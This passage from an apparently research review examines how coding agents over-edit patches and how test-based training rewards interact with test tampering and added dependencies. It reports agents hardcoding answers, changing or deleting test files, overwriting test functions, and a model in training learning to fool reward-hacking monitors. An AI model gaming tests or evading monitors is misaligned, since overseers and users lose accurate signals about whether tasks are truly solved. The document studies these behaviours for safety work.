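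Each planted bug also has a small fix, whereas a real issue may require changes in several places. Ke and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both leave whole repositories to future work.

The effect of model size is harder to determine. In Ke and colleagues' runs, the 7B model lost more minimal repairs than the 3B model in both languages. Among the Qwen2.5-Coder models that Zhu and colleagues tested without further training, the excess rose from 0.108 at 14 billion parameters to 0.127 at 32 billion. Neither result suggests that size alone would solve the problem, but the largest current models are much larger than any of these.

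Some repository-level training runs with test-based rewards are very large. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight trillion-parameter model, on 1,000 repository tasks and 700 command-line tasks. On the repository tasks, the reward was the share of fail-to-pass tests that passed, or 0 if any pass-to-pass test failed. Pass@1 on the DeepSWE benchmark rose from 31.0% to 43.4%, while the median number of steps per attempt fell from 150 to 98.

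An agent can take fewer steps without writing smaller patches, and training does not always reduce the number of steps. In the run that *SWE-Master* (2026) describes, the number of turns gradually increased as the reward rose. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) gives more direct evidence about the size of what agents write, but it measures their tests rather than their patches. The median length of a test fell from 42 lines to 39 in one reinforcement learning run and from 42 to 33 in another, even though the tests made more checks.

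Even if patch size were measured, an increase would not necessarily mean over-editing. Before training, Kimi's failed attempts on DeepSWE were mostly near misses, with a median of 86% of the target tests passing. On some tasks that only the trained model solved, Mehta and colleagues found that the original model had left out a requirement and the trained one had implemented the whole specification. Patches for such tasks should get longer because the earlier ones were incomplete. Growth would be a sign of over-editing only if the added code was unnecessary, or if patches also grew on tasks the model could already solve.

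Without figures from before training, the size of a finished agent's patches gives only a rough indication of whether training made them larger. Luo and colleagues measured the patches of DeepSWE, an agent (unrelated to the benchmark) that was trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its successful patches contained on average 70% more changed lines than those written by the repositories' developers, while the median across the 28 systems compared was 122% more. So reinforcement learning on repository tasks does not always produce an agent with unusually large patches, though DeepSWE's patches may still have grown during training.

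## Do today's coding agents change more than they need to?

Many current models change far more code than the bug requires when they repair single functions. In whole repositories, agents also write longer patches than developers do, but on bug-fixing tasks most of the extra material is tests and documentation. How much of the remaining code is unnecessary depends on how researchers define "necessary", and their definitions differ.

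### Single functions with a known minimal fix

Zhu and colleagues built a benchmark in which they know the smallest fix in advance. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, an existing set of programming tasks, and planted one or two small bugs in each, such as replacing `<` with `<=` or ending a loop one step late. They kept a task only if the bugs made the function fail its original tests. The smallest fix is to undo the planted bugs, which takes a single-token change in half the tasks and never touches more than two lines.

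Zhu and colleagues tested 50 configurations of leading models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately. They gave each model the task description and the buggy function with the request "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." The excess edit distance of the passing repairs averaged 0.195. The median function has 102 tokens, so a typical passing repair changed about 20 tokens more than necessary.

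The averages hide large differences between models. The table shows some of the reasoning configurations and the effect of adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" to the request.

| Model | Pass@1 | Excess edit distance | Excess with the added words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.912 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.863 | 0.097 | 0.048 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.858 | 0.145 | 0.077 |
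| GPT-5.5 | 0.823 | 0.299 | 0.159 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.723 | 0.395 | 0.226 |
| GPT-5 | 0.713 | 0.438 | 0.228 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 82% of the functions, but its excess was five times that of Claude Opus 4.6. To repair the off-by-one error described earlier, GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines, while the models that edited least inserted a median of two. Models did not rewrite the most on the hardest bugs. Wrong slice boundaries had the highest excess, 0.353, even though models passed 87% of the time on them, more often than on any other type of bug that Zhu and colleagues single out for large edits.

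The three developers who found repairs with a smaller excess easier to review also judged them more faithful to the original code in 96.9% of the decided cases, so the measure reflects a difference that reviewers notice.

Zhu and colleagues collected 8,195 passing repairs from five leading models. To see what large repairs contain, they had GPT-5.5 label the 530 repairs with an excess of at least 0.5, allowing several labels per repair.

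| Type of change | Share of large repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive checks and fallbacks | 64.2% | Adds JSON parsing and checks for infinite values when only one condition was wrong |
| Rewritten data flow | 63.2% | Replaces a simple count with new dictionaries and loops |
| Changed outputs or side effects | 34.7% | Writes one JSON array instead of one record per line |
| Added features | 23.6% | Adds a legend, a grid and extra curves to a plot |
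| Backup resources | 3.2% | Adds a built-in word list in case the usual one is missing |

The changed outputs are the most worrying of these, because another program that reads the file one record at a time would stop working even though the function's own tests still pass.

GPT-5.5 labelled the repairs and wrote 213 of them. Excluding those 213, the share with defensive checks falls to 53.0% and the share with rewritten data flow rises to 69.7%, so these remain the two most common types. Such large repairs make up only about 6% of the passing repairs, and half of all passing repairs had an excess of 0.1 or less.

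### Larger patches in whole repositories

For whole repositories, Luo and colleagues compared 28 repair systems from the public SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as it stood in November 2025. For each task a system solved, they divided the number of lines it added and deleted by the number in the developer patch, then averaged these ratios for each system.

All 28 systems changed more code than the developers did. The median system's successful patches changed 121.78% more lines and touched 13% more files. They also had 44% higher cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through the code.

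On average, the systems changed more lines than the developers did, with the excess ranging from 18% for Agentless to more than 15,000% for a system from Zai. Some of the extreme figures come from files that are not part of the fix. In each of the four systems above 1,000%, at least 79% of the successful patches included edits to tests or scripts for reproducing the bug. But the median system included such edits in only seven successful patches. Trae included none and still averaged 98% more changed lines than the developers.

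The method of averaging also matters, because an average of ratios gives small fixes a lot of weight. Suppose a developer changes 2 lines for one task and 100 for another, and an agent changes 6 and 90. The agent's ratios are 3 and 0.9, which average 1.95, so its patches appear almost twice as large, even though it changed 96 lines in total and the developer changed 102. This average reasonably describes the experience of someone who reviews many small fixes, but it does not show that agents write twice as much code overall.

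### Removing one block at a time

Goel and colleagues object that the size of a patch does not show whether its extra edits are needed. They studied 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all running in the same agent harness, GitHub Copilot CLI. Their data cover 6,728 successful patches for SWE-bench Verified and 932 for DeepSWE, the benchmark of longer tasks. They tested each patch as follows:

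1. Split the patch into blocks. A block is a run of changed lines in one file. Changes with at most one unchanged line between them form a single block, and so does a new file.
2. Restore one block to its original state and keep the rest of the patch.
3. Run the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests again. If a test fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.
4. Put the block back and repeat the test with the next one.

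Necessity precision is the share of a patch's blocks that are needed to pass the tests. Attempt 2 at the basket bug has two blocks, the check for a missing basket and the change from `-=` to `+=`. Both tests still pass if the check is removed, but the fail-to-pass test fails if the change to `+=` is undone, so the necessity precision is 1/2. The developer patch has only one block, which is needed, so it scores 1.

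The method is much better at detecting separate additions than rewrites. If an agent replaces a whole function in one continuous block, restoring the original code brings back the bug, so the rewrite scores 1 even if most of it was unnecessary. This is a serious limitation because rewritten data flow is one of the two main kinds of over-editing that Zhu and colleagues found in single functions.

Patches with a single block of code make up half of the developer patches and 62% of Claude Sonnet 5's patches on SWE-bench Verified, and all of them automatically score 1 for code. Among patches with several code blocks, the average score is 0.729 for developers and about 0.75 for agents.

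The method can also count a needed block as unneeded. If two blocks handle the same case, the tests still pass when either one is removed, so both count as unneeded even though one has to stay. More often, the error occurs because the tests do not check what the block does.

### How much of the code is needed?

On SWE-bench Verified, the median model in Goel and colleagues' study changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers did, but this comparison leaves out the tests the developers wrote. The ratio was 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 for code alone, without documentation, comments or configuration, so the median model changed less code than the developers.

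Goel and colleagues count all test edits, along with any other unneeded blocks, as "extra edits". Of these, 61% were edits to tests, 21% to code, 13% to documentation, and 5% to comments or formatting. The harness restores the test files before grading, so the method cannot determine whether a test edit is needed. The 61% therefore includes tests that a reviewer might want.

The newer study's ratio of 2.33 is close to the 2.2 that Luo and colleagues found, but the two figures have different causes. In the newer study, 81.5% of patches edit a test file, and test edits account for most of the difference in length. In the older study, few of the median system's patches edit a test file. The studies also use different models, agent harnesses and averaging methods, so they do not show that the same behavior has persisted.

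Goel and colleagues' comparison of whether code is needed depends on how they treat code that the tests do not check. They ran the scripts that compare the program's behaviour with and without a block on the developers' version too. The stricter check still counts the block as needed if the developers' version behaved like the agent's full patch and unlike the patch without the block. A more lenient check counts a block as needed if removing it changes any behaviour.

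| A block counts as needed if removing it... | Agents | Developers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes a test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 | +2.3 points |
| makes a test fail or loses behaviour that the developers' version has | 0.925 | 0.970 | −4.5 points |
| makes a test fail or changes any behaviour | 0.978 | 0.970 | +0.8 points |

Judged by tests alone, 11 of the 18 models left less unneeded code than developers, and three, all from Google's Gemini Flash series, left more. Under the stricter check, 12 models left more unneeded code than developers and none left less.

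The stricter check favours developers because it uses their version as the standard. A developer's untested block always counts as needed if it changes the program's behaviour, but an agent's counts only if the developers made an equivalent change. If an agent adds a sensible safeguard that the developers did not think of, the check counts it as unneeded. The test-only comparison, however, is too generous to agents, because it treats unrequested behaviour the same as an untested part of the real fix. Neither result settles whether agents over-edit more than people do.

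The evidence is firmer that agents leave some unnecessary code behind. Judged by the tests, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded. This average includes single-block patches, which automatically count as having no unneeded code. When the blocks from all patches are pooled, about 26% of the agents' blocks were unneeded, compared with 33% of the developers'.

Of the unneeded blocks that Goel and colleagues probed, 89% changed the program's behaviour and 11% made no difference in any probe. In 35% of the probed blocks, the developers' version behaved the same way as the agent's, so the block was probably part of the fix that the tests missed. In 45%, the developers' version behaved as if the block were absent, so the agent had added behaviour that the developers had not. The rest of the blocks that changed behaviour gave mixed results or matched neither version.

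The amount of unneeded code also varies a lot between models of similar ability. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash each solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Sonnet 5 left an average of 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task, while Gemini 3.7 Flash left 1.23. Nobody has yet checked whether human reviewers would remove the blocks that the method identifies, though Goel and colleagues have prepared a study to do so.

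### Tasks that add features

The results differ on DeepSWE, whose tasks mostly add features and whose patches contain about six times as many blocks as those for SWE-bench Verified. On DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were code and only 26% were tests. Necessity precision for code was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, so about a fifth of the code blocks in an average patch from either group were not needed to pass the tests. Goel and colleagues did not apply the behavioural checks to this benchmark. Some of these blocks probably implement requirements that the tests do not cover, so one fifth is an upper limit on the share of unnecessary code blocks.

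The negative correlation between solving tasks and writing needed code, −0.59 across 17 models, appears only on this benchmark. It weakens slightly, to −0.52, when adjusted for which tasks each model solved. Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 68% of the tasks with a necessity precision of 0.730, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50% with 0.866. But Kimi K3 solved 66% with 0.822, so a model can solve many of these tasks without leaving as much unneeded code as Gemini does.

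Developers' patches are a poor standard of minimality on large tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, another benchmark of longer tasks, passing the tests required only about half of the developers' code blocks. The two models that Goel and colleagues tested there scored about 0.60. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) found that a Claude Opus model solved tasks with larger patches than the reference on one benchmark, FeatBench, and smaller ones on another, FeatureBench. It recommends inspecting the cause of such differences, since extra files may contain necessary integration work and a short patch may be incomplete and still pass the tests.

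Under-editing, or leaving out changes that a task requires, can be just as hard for tests to detect. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a program called CronTab work under Python 3. Its change passed the tests for that task and the next one, but after later updates to the project, 8 of 10 tests failed because the code relied on undefined names. The agent had fixed only the symptoms that the tests exercised, while the developers' change had met the requirement throughout the module. Comparing patch sizes could have made the agent's change look better.

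### What maintainers reject

A more direct way to judge a patch is to ask the people who maintain the project. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change that awaits review.) Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests.

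The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by this baseline, so a model whose patches maintainers would accept for 34% of tasks gets an adjusted score of 34 / 68 = 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than those from the automatic grader.

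The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a patch: poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to fix the issue. Poor code quality includes unnecessarily long code, but also poor style and departures from a project's conventions. The study does not count these separately, so we can't tell how many patches the maintainers rejected for over-editing. Patches that do not fix the issue may well be too small.

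GPT-5 did substantially worse than the Claude models on code quality. It also had the most excess editing of any configuration that Zhu and colleagues tested on single functions. These results are consistent with reviewers rejecting patches because of over-editing, but one model is not enough to show this.

METR removed leftover debugging files and told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. But the agents had no chance to revise their patches after a review, as a human contributor normally would. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may differ for current models.

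### Repeated requests to refactor

Agents also edit code that has no bug. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) studied refactoring, which means improving the structure of code without changing what it does. The researchers gave five models 60 small Java programs that were already clean: 50 standard solutions to algorithm problems and 10 highly graded student projects. The models worked in the agent harnesses Codex and Claude Code. A simulated developer then asked for more refactoring ten times in a row, without saying what to change or why.

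The agents left the code unchanged in only 454 of 3,000 turns. On the algorithm problems, the total number of lines they changed before first declining to edit ranged from 8 times the length of the original program (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 31 times (GPT-5.4). On the much longer student projects, the total was 0.47 to 0.88 times the original length. Automatic measures of code quality improved mostly in the first turn. Later turns added code and made the classes more dependent on each other.

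Models that declined to change the code sometimes changed it later when the requests continued. On the algorithm problems, Claude Opus 4.8 first left the code alone after about three turns on average, sooner than any other model, but its later changes totaled 6.7 times the length of the original program. On the student projects, it edited the code in 71.7% of the turns in which it appeared to claim that no change was needed. Jiang and colleagues detected these claims by searching for key phrases, so some of the contradictions may be misread replies.

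The user in this study asked for every edit, and the researchers designed a user who would not accept a refusal, so the study doesn't measure over-editing during a repair. It does show that agents make large changes when there is no failing test to fix. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to go along with a user even when the user is wrong, which earlier research links to training on human preferences.

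### Is the training reward to blame?

None of these measurements shows that a test-based reward is the cause. The models were typically trained with a combination of human code, examples of good answers, people's preferences and automatic rewards, and the measurements do not separate the effects of these stages. Zhu and colleagues did vary the reward in their training experiment, but they used a small model that repaired single functions. They also give no score for the untrained model on the same test, so the experiment does not show that rewarding correctness alone makes edits larger. Luo and colleagues and Goel and colleagues analyse only successful patches, so their figures can't show whether larger edits pass more often than smaller ones, which would make a test-based reward actively favour them.

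Part of the excess comes from the instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' study, asking models to keep the original code reduced the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131, with reductions in all 50 configurations, and raised Pass@1 by 2.3 points. The standard request to "fix and complete" a function could be read as an invitation to add to it. Since models make smaller repairs when asked to, their larger repairs partly reflect how they interpret the standard request. That interpretation might come from training with test-based rewards, but it might also come from training on human preferences or examples.

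Instructions to keep changes small seem to matter less in whole repositories. In Luo and colleagues' survey, systems that explicitly gave the model this instruction changed an average of 209% more lines than developers did, compared with 191% for systems that did not. But the systems also differed in their models and methods, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the instruction.

The survey gives clearer evidence that the agent harness matters, because several systems used the same model. With Claude 4 Sonnet, patches were on average 82% larger than the developer's in Lingxi, 133% larger in Moatless and 691% larger in SWE-agent. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they were 18% larger in Agentless and 1,009% larger in SWE-agent. The model's training cannot explain these differences, since it was the same in each system. Systems that revise a patch repeatedly also produced larger patches,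 which exceeded the developer's by an average of 406%, compared with 96% for the other systems.

The harness seems to strongly influence how much an agent writes, including tests and leftover scripts, but the share of code that is needed depends mostly on the model. Goel and colleagues compared the same models in different agent harnesses on tasks solved in both, and average necessity precision, which measures this share, changed by less than 0.02. For example, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.911 in the agent mode of the editor VS Code and 0.909 in Copilot CLI. The ranking of models was also moderately similar on SWE-bench Verified and DeepSWE.

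That suggests the cause lies in how the models were made, but it doesn't show which stage of training is responsible. Before their main experiments, Goel and colleagues registered a prediction that much of the unneeded code would be left over from debugging. If less than 15% of it was, they planned to look for causes in training instead. Debugging accounted for 26% of all the extra edits, but nearly all of those were tests, and it accounted for only 4% of the extra code. They now recommend training models to write less unneeded code, but they have not tested which part of training produces it.

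## When does a test reward pay for editing tests or adding dependencies?

Whether a test-based reward favors editing tests or adding dependencies depends on what the test harness restores after the agent stops. Weakening a test can raise the reward only if the weakened version is still in place when the harness computes the score. Likewise, an agent can make its code depend on a new package without losing reward only if the package is still available when the tests run.

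### Three ways to grade an edited test

Suppose the web shop's repository already contains the test that prices 3 and 4 must total 7, and the agent can edit it. Four attempts at the basket bug treat the tests differently:

- Attempt A fixes the bug and leaves the tests alone.
- Attempt B makes the same fix and adds a test for a basket with a single price.
- Attempt C leaves the bug in place and changes the expected total in the test from 7 to −7.
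- Attempt D tries to fix the bug, fails, and leaves the tests alone.

The table shows each attempt's reward under three kinds of grading, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

| Attempt | Harness restores the official tests | Harness runs the tests as the agent left them | Harness rejects any test edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: fix only | 1 (+1) | 1 (+0.58) | 1 (+1.73) |
| B: fix and a new test | 1 (+1) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
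| C: weakened test, no fix | 0 (−1) | 1 (+0.58) | 0 (−0.58) |
| D: failed fix | 0 (−1) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |

If the harness restores the official tests, A and B score the same, so adding the new test doesn't change B's reward. C scores 0 because the bug is still there, and it would score 0 without the test edit too. If the harness runs the edited tests, C gets as much reinforcement as a real fix. Rejecting every test edit prevents this, but B then gets the same negative advantage as C, so training discourages useful tests along with harmful changes.

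SWE-bench and *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure work, both take the first approach. The *InfraDev* harness applies the agent's patch to a clean copy of the repository in a separate container and then replaces the whole test directory with the official one.

Restoring the test files is not always enough, because other files can determine which tests run. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service that Amazon uses to run and grade coding agents during reinforcement learning. The grader restores the official tests and drops test-configuration files from the agent's patch, because an earlier agent had used one to bypass the tests. Before training, the team checks that each task's reference patch passes and that an empty patch fails. In two SWE-bench Verified tasks the empty patch passed, so an agent could have earned the reward without changing any code.

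*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) deliberately gives agents access to the tests. The agents solve programming problems in a folder that contains a test script and most of the test cases, and they can edit both. The benchmark flags any change to these files as possible cheating, and a training reward could apply the same rule by giving 0 to any solution that comes with such a change. That rule would penalize some correct solutions. On 3.4% of the sound problems, Google's Gemini CLI deleted the test script after its solution had passed, and every one of those solutions was correct. Gabor and colleagues suspect that Gemini had learned to clean up test files it had created itself.

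### Most test edits are additions, and many are useful

Agents often edit tests even when the edits cannot affect their score, as they did in 81.5% of Goel and colleagues' SWE-bench Verified patches.

Goel and colleagues evaluated the added tests by running them against the same planted bugs they had used to check the other tests. The table shows the result alongside the two earlier figures.

| Tests | Bugs caught |
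|---|---|
| Existing regression tests in the relevant files | 45.6% |
| Tests the agent added | 68.1% |
| The task's own grading tests | 77.1% |

The agents' new or strengthened tests also caught 102 bugs that the grading tests missed, or 22.7% of the missed bugs and 5.2% of the total. A maintainer would probably want many of these tests, but a harness that restores the official files gives no credit for them.

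The comparison with existing tests somewhat favors the agents' tests, because all the planted bugs were in code that the agent had just patched, where its new tests concentrate. Planted bugs also show only whether a test detects a change from the agent's version. If the agent misunderstood the issue and wrote a test that expects the wrong result, the test would still detect such changes and count as effective. This is a real possibility because agents wrote most of the tests after the fix, and few of the tests visibly failed before the fix and passed after it.

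The new tests caught 73.2% of the bugs in code that the task needed but only 31.2% of those in unneeded code. So an agent that adds a fallback nobody asked for often leaves it without an effective test.

Writing tests could still raise the reward indirectly, because an agent that tests its fix may find a mistake and correct it before submitting. However, Goel and colleagues found that agents seldom revised a fix, which limits how much this can explain the habit of writing tests. Writing tests also takes extra steps, which would count against the agent under a penalty on long attempts, such as the one Golubev and colleagues use. The habit may come largely from human code, in which a bug fix often arrives with a test, but nobody has traced it to a particular stage of training.

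### How often do agents tamper with tests?

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team had an automated reviewer read attempts at real training tasks by one of its models, Qwen-Turbo, and label behaviour that might let the model pass without properly solving the task. The model passed the tests in 59.99% of all attempts.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
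| Changing tests or their expected results | 3.69% | 47.29% |
| Changing the test configuration or environment | 8.25% | 41.47% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.00% | 51.62% |
| Reasoning about how the grader works | 8.78% | 56.39% |
| Retrieving an existing solution | 4.32% | 72.34% |

The first two rows include more than attempts to cheat, so they are less alarming than they may look. In the first row's example, an agent working on Django, a Python web framework, wrote a new file in the test folder to reproduce the bug. It had noted an instruction that it did not have to modify the tests, which does not strictly forbid doing so. The second row covers changes to timeouts, test selection and required package versions, some of which a real fix may need. In its example, an agent planned to skip certain tests on versions of a library that lack the feature under test. The Qwen Team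 says that reviewers must distinguish such cases from legitimate handling of compatibility.

The 3.69% can't include every new test file either, unless Qwen-Turbo writes far fewer tests than the models Goel and colleagues studied. The reviewer apparently flagged some harmless additions but not others, so the figure is best read as a rough upper limit on deliberate weakening of tests.

Attempts with either kind of tampering passed less often than average. The Qwen Team had already hardened these environments against known leaks and concludes that this reduced the advantage of such shortcuts. The lower pass rates fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because a model may change tests mainly on tasks it can't solve. The grader's rules can also influence what an agent does with tests. In one example, an agent that was unsure whether to undo its changes to a test file decided based on whether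 the grader would replace the file anyway.

Gabor and colleagues found even less tampering in a setting where it was easy. They gave three commercial agents 145 valid programming problems. Codex, running GPT-5, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, never modified or deleted a test file. Gemini CLI modified one on 0.7% of the problems, in addition to the deletions described above. Hardcoding, in which the agent writes the expected answers into its solution, was about as rare, at 0% to 2.1%.

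Hardcoding was much more common on nine further problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. Codex hardcoded answers on four of the nine, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two, but none of the three agents changed the test files.

Newer models do change test files. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) ran eight models from 2026 five times on each of nine faulty problems from *EvilGenie*. The models cheated in 85 of the 360 runs (23.6%), by hardcoding in 50 and by changing the test files in 35 (9.7%). On nine sound problems, the cheating rate was close to zero. The 9.7% figure overstates how often a typical current model would tamper with faulty tests, because Gomez counts any change to the test files as cheating, even if the solution is correct, and left out six other models that cheated too rarely in a first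 screening.

*ImpossibleBench* (2025) tests models on tasks that no honest solution can pass. Leading models often cheated, up to 76% of the time according to Gomez, and stronger models generally cheated more.

Faulty tests prevent an agent from earning the reward honestly. If only the attempts that altered the tests pass in a GRPO group, only they get a positive advantage. Real training sets contain such tasks, including the one described earlier whose tests require a typo. If the harness restores the official tests, every attempt at such a task gets 0 unless it matches the faulty tests by luck or hardcoding, so the model learns nothing from changing the tests.

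Clear instructions also reduce cheating. When Gomez added a written policy against changing test files and hardcoding answers, runs with changed test files fell from 35 to 23 and hardcoding fell from 50 to 12. Adding a tool for reporting broken tests reduced the overall cheating rate to 5.3% and the number of runs with changed test files to 15. All the remaining cases came from two Gemini models. The share of problems solved hardly changed, so the models did not need to cheat to reach their usual level.

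### Training with and without the loophole

These rates don't show whether the reward taught the models to tamper. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) ran a controlled experiment in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train the small model Qwen3-4B on single programming problems, rated medium or hard on LeetCode. The model's answer could replace the function that runs the tests in one version of the experiment but not in the other. They repeated each version ten times with the training data in a different order.

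When the loophole was open, the model learned to overwrite the tests without being prompted to or shown examples. The reward actively favoured this, in the sense used earlier, because honest attempts passed about 35% of the time around when the behaviour took hold, whereas overwriting the tests guaranteed a pass. Including easier problems in the training data reduced the cheating, as one would expect, because honest attempts then succeed more often.

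Wong and colleagues also left the loophole open and tried to detect its use. One monitor was a larger language model that judged each answer, and another used the trained model's internal activity. Both lowered the reward when they detected cheating, but most runs still ended with a model that cheated. The model learned to produce answers that the monitors misjudged, so their accuracy before training poorly predicted how well they worked during it. The researchers also simulated monitors that made at least as many mistakes, but at random. These worked as well or better, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to exploit. With the language-model judge, the final model solved only slightly more problems honestly than before training, and far fewer than the model trained with the loophole closed.

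*The Verification Horizon* reports a much more successful monitor for whole repositories. The monitor checked each attempt's commands, network requests and edits for signs of a shortcut and reduced the reward when it found one. The Qwen Team also had a reviewer look for new shortcuts during training and added them to the monitor's list. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench for models trained with and without the monitor.

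| | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that triggered the monitor | 37.76% | 1.31% |
| Passed and triggered the monitor | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passed without triggering it ("clean") | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| All passing attempts | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row, the sum of the two above it, fell by 7.7 points. The monitored model is therefore worse when judged by tests alone, even though it solved many more tasks without a flagged shortcut. In the unmonitored run, clean solutions became much rarer late in training while the overall pass rate stayed high.

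We can learn little about test edits from these figures, because the shortcuts that *The Verification Horizon* lists for the monitor are ways of looking up the answer, such as searching for the original pull request or opening the published fix. The monitor also determines which solutions count as clean, so a shortcut that it missed would improve the reported result. Wong and colleagues could check every answer against the truth, which is how they discovered that their monitors were failing. The Qwen Team's approach may still be stronger, because a visit to a web page is easier to recognise than a deceptive answer and because the team kept updating the list. But for test edits, a harness that restores the official files removes the incentive without having to recognise the behaviour.

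Restoring the files doesn't stop agents from writing code that fits only the visible tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tests that check each feature separately and held back tests that combine the features. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but agents still failed held-back tests, especially when they used smaller models.

### What happens to a new package?

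A dependency is an outside package that a program needs to run. Suppose some of the web shop's prices arrive as text, such as "€3.00", and an agent uses a currency package to convert them. Its patch can pass only if the package is available during grading, and the agent can affect this only in some set-ups.

| What the harness grades | Package the agent installed itself | Package already in the task image |
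|---|---|---|
| The patch in a fresh image, without network access | Fails, because the package is missing | Can pass |
| The patch in a fresh image, with network access | Can pass if the build or test command downloads it | Can pass |
| The agent's final container | Can pass | Can pass |

An image is a saved copy of an operating system with the project and its packages, and a container is a running copy of an image. In the first set-up, an attempt that relies on a new package scores 0 even if its code is correct, so training favours attempts that don't need one. In the last set-up, installing a package doesn't lower the reward, and training will favour it if it makes the attempt more likely to pass.

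The right-hand column has a less obvious problem. A task image may include packages that the project does not list among its requirements, perhaps because a test tool needs them. A patch that imports one of these packages would pass in all three set-ups but crash on a customer's machine.

Benchmarks differ in which of these they use. *RRSI* (2026), a paper on improving agent harnesses, describes two benchmarks. For SWE-bench Verified, the harness applies the patch to a snapshot of the repository. For Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, it runs hidden tests after the agent stops. *SWE-Residual* (2026) explains that an agent's work in Terminal-Bench can change the whole machine, including its installed packages, and runs the task's original checks on a machine in that state. It is hard to keep full control over packages there, since the task itself may be to set up software.

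Amazon's training service grades the patch in a second sandbox made from the same image, with outgoing network traffic blocked. It can also reuse grading sandboxes to save time, so a package left over from one attempt could help the next one pass. Resetting the repository with Git does not remove such packages. Yan and colleagues therefore record the installed packages and other settings when they create a sandbox, then restore this state or delete the sandbox after each use.

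Blocking network access also causes grading errors. When Yan and colleagues graded the 500 reference patches of SWE-bench Verified under different conditions, the results for 11 changed because the tests had no outgoing access. A correct solution to one of those tasks could lose its reward for a reason unrelated to the code.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar error with dependencies. Lego-RL, a training environment, stores the packages that tests need in the task image so that the tests can run offline. For some Go tasks, the reference fix updates a package, and the image contains the version used in that fix. If an agent solves the task correctly with a different version, the harness can't download it and the attempt scores 0.

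SWE-bench Pro avoids this by keeping network access on during grading, because some of its Go tasks download packages when the tests run. If the agent adds a new Go package to the project's dependency list, the package could therefore be downloaded in time for the tests to pass. SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a related benchmark, blocks code-hosting sites, where an agent might find the published fix, but allows access to the services that supply packages.

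The Qwen Team disables network access for training tasks that do not require it. In a separate evaluation of how well models build whole repositories, it also blocks package installation so that models have to rely on their own abilities. Under these limits, an agent can use what is already in the image or write the missing function itself, which makes the patch larger. A harness that discourages new packages might therefore lead agents to write more new code, though nobody seems to have measured this.

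### Do agents add packages they do not need?

No published experiment appears to have compared how many packages the same model adds when it is trained with tests run in a fresh image and when it is trained with tests run in its final container. The available studies count packages in finished work, mostly from commercial agents whose training is unknown, so they can't show how the reward affected the count.

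Twist and Zhang found that agents rarely add dependencies in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2025). They examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents in popular open-source projects. The agent's code imported a library in 29.5% of them, but only 1.3% added a new dependency. The share was 2.8% in Python and 6.1% in C#. Most of the commonly added packages were for testing and development, not for the running program. Twist and Zhang suggest that agents may avoid new packages because they struggle to install them and resolve version conflicts. The low rate would also be consistent with training in images where new packages fail, but they did not test either explanation.

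In a second study of the same collection, *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 pull requests by agents. About 24,000 of the changes (45%) were additions, whereas Twist and Zhang counted 2,128 additions.

The gap exists partly because Singla and colleagues included more pull requests and more programming languages. Twist and Zhang also ignored lock files, which list all the packages that a project's own dependencies need in turn, while Singla and colleagues do not mention leaving them out. The lower count may also miss some additions. It contains only nine TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests out of 7,480, and those nine added a total of 95 packages, which looks more like a count of newly created projects than of ordinary additions. The true rate for agents is probably between the two results.

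Neither study finds that agents add more packages than people. Twist and Zhang did not compare agents with people. In Singla and colleagues' data, agents added or updated an average of 1.1 dependencies per pull request, while people averaged 6.1. The people may have been doing larger or different tasks, and a few pull requests with hundreds of changes could dominate such averages. Singla and colleagues also stress that the data do not show whether an added package was necessary.

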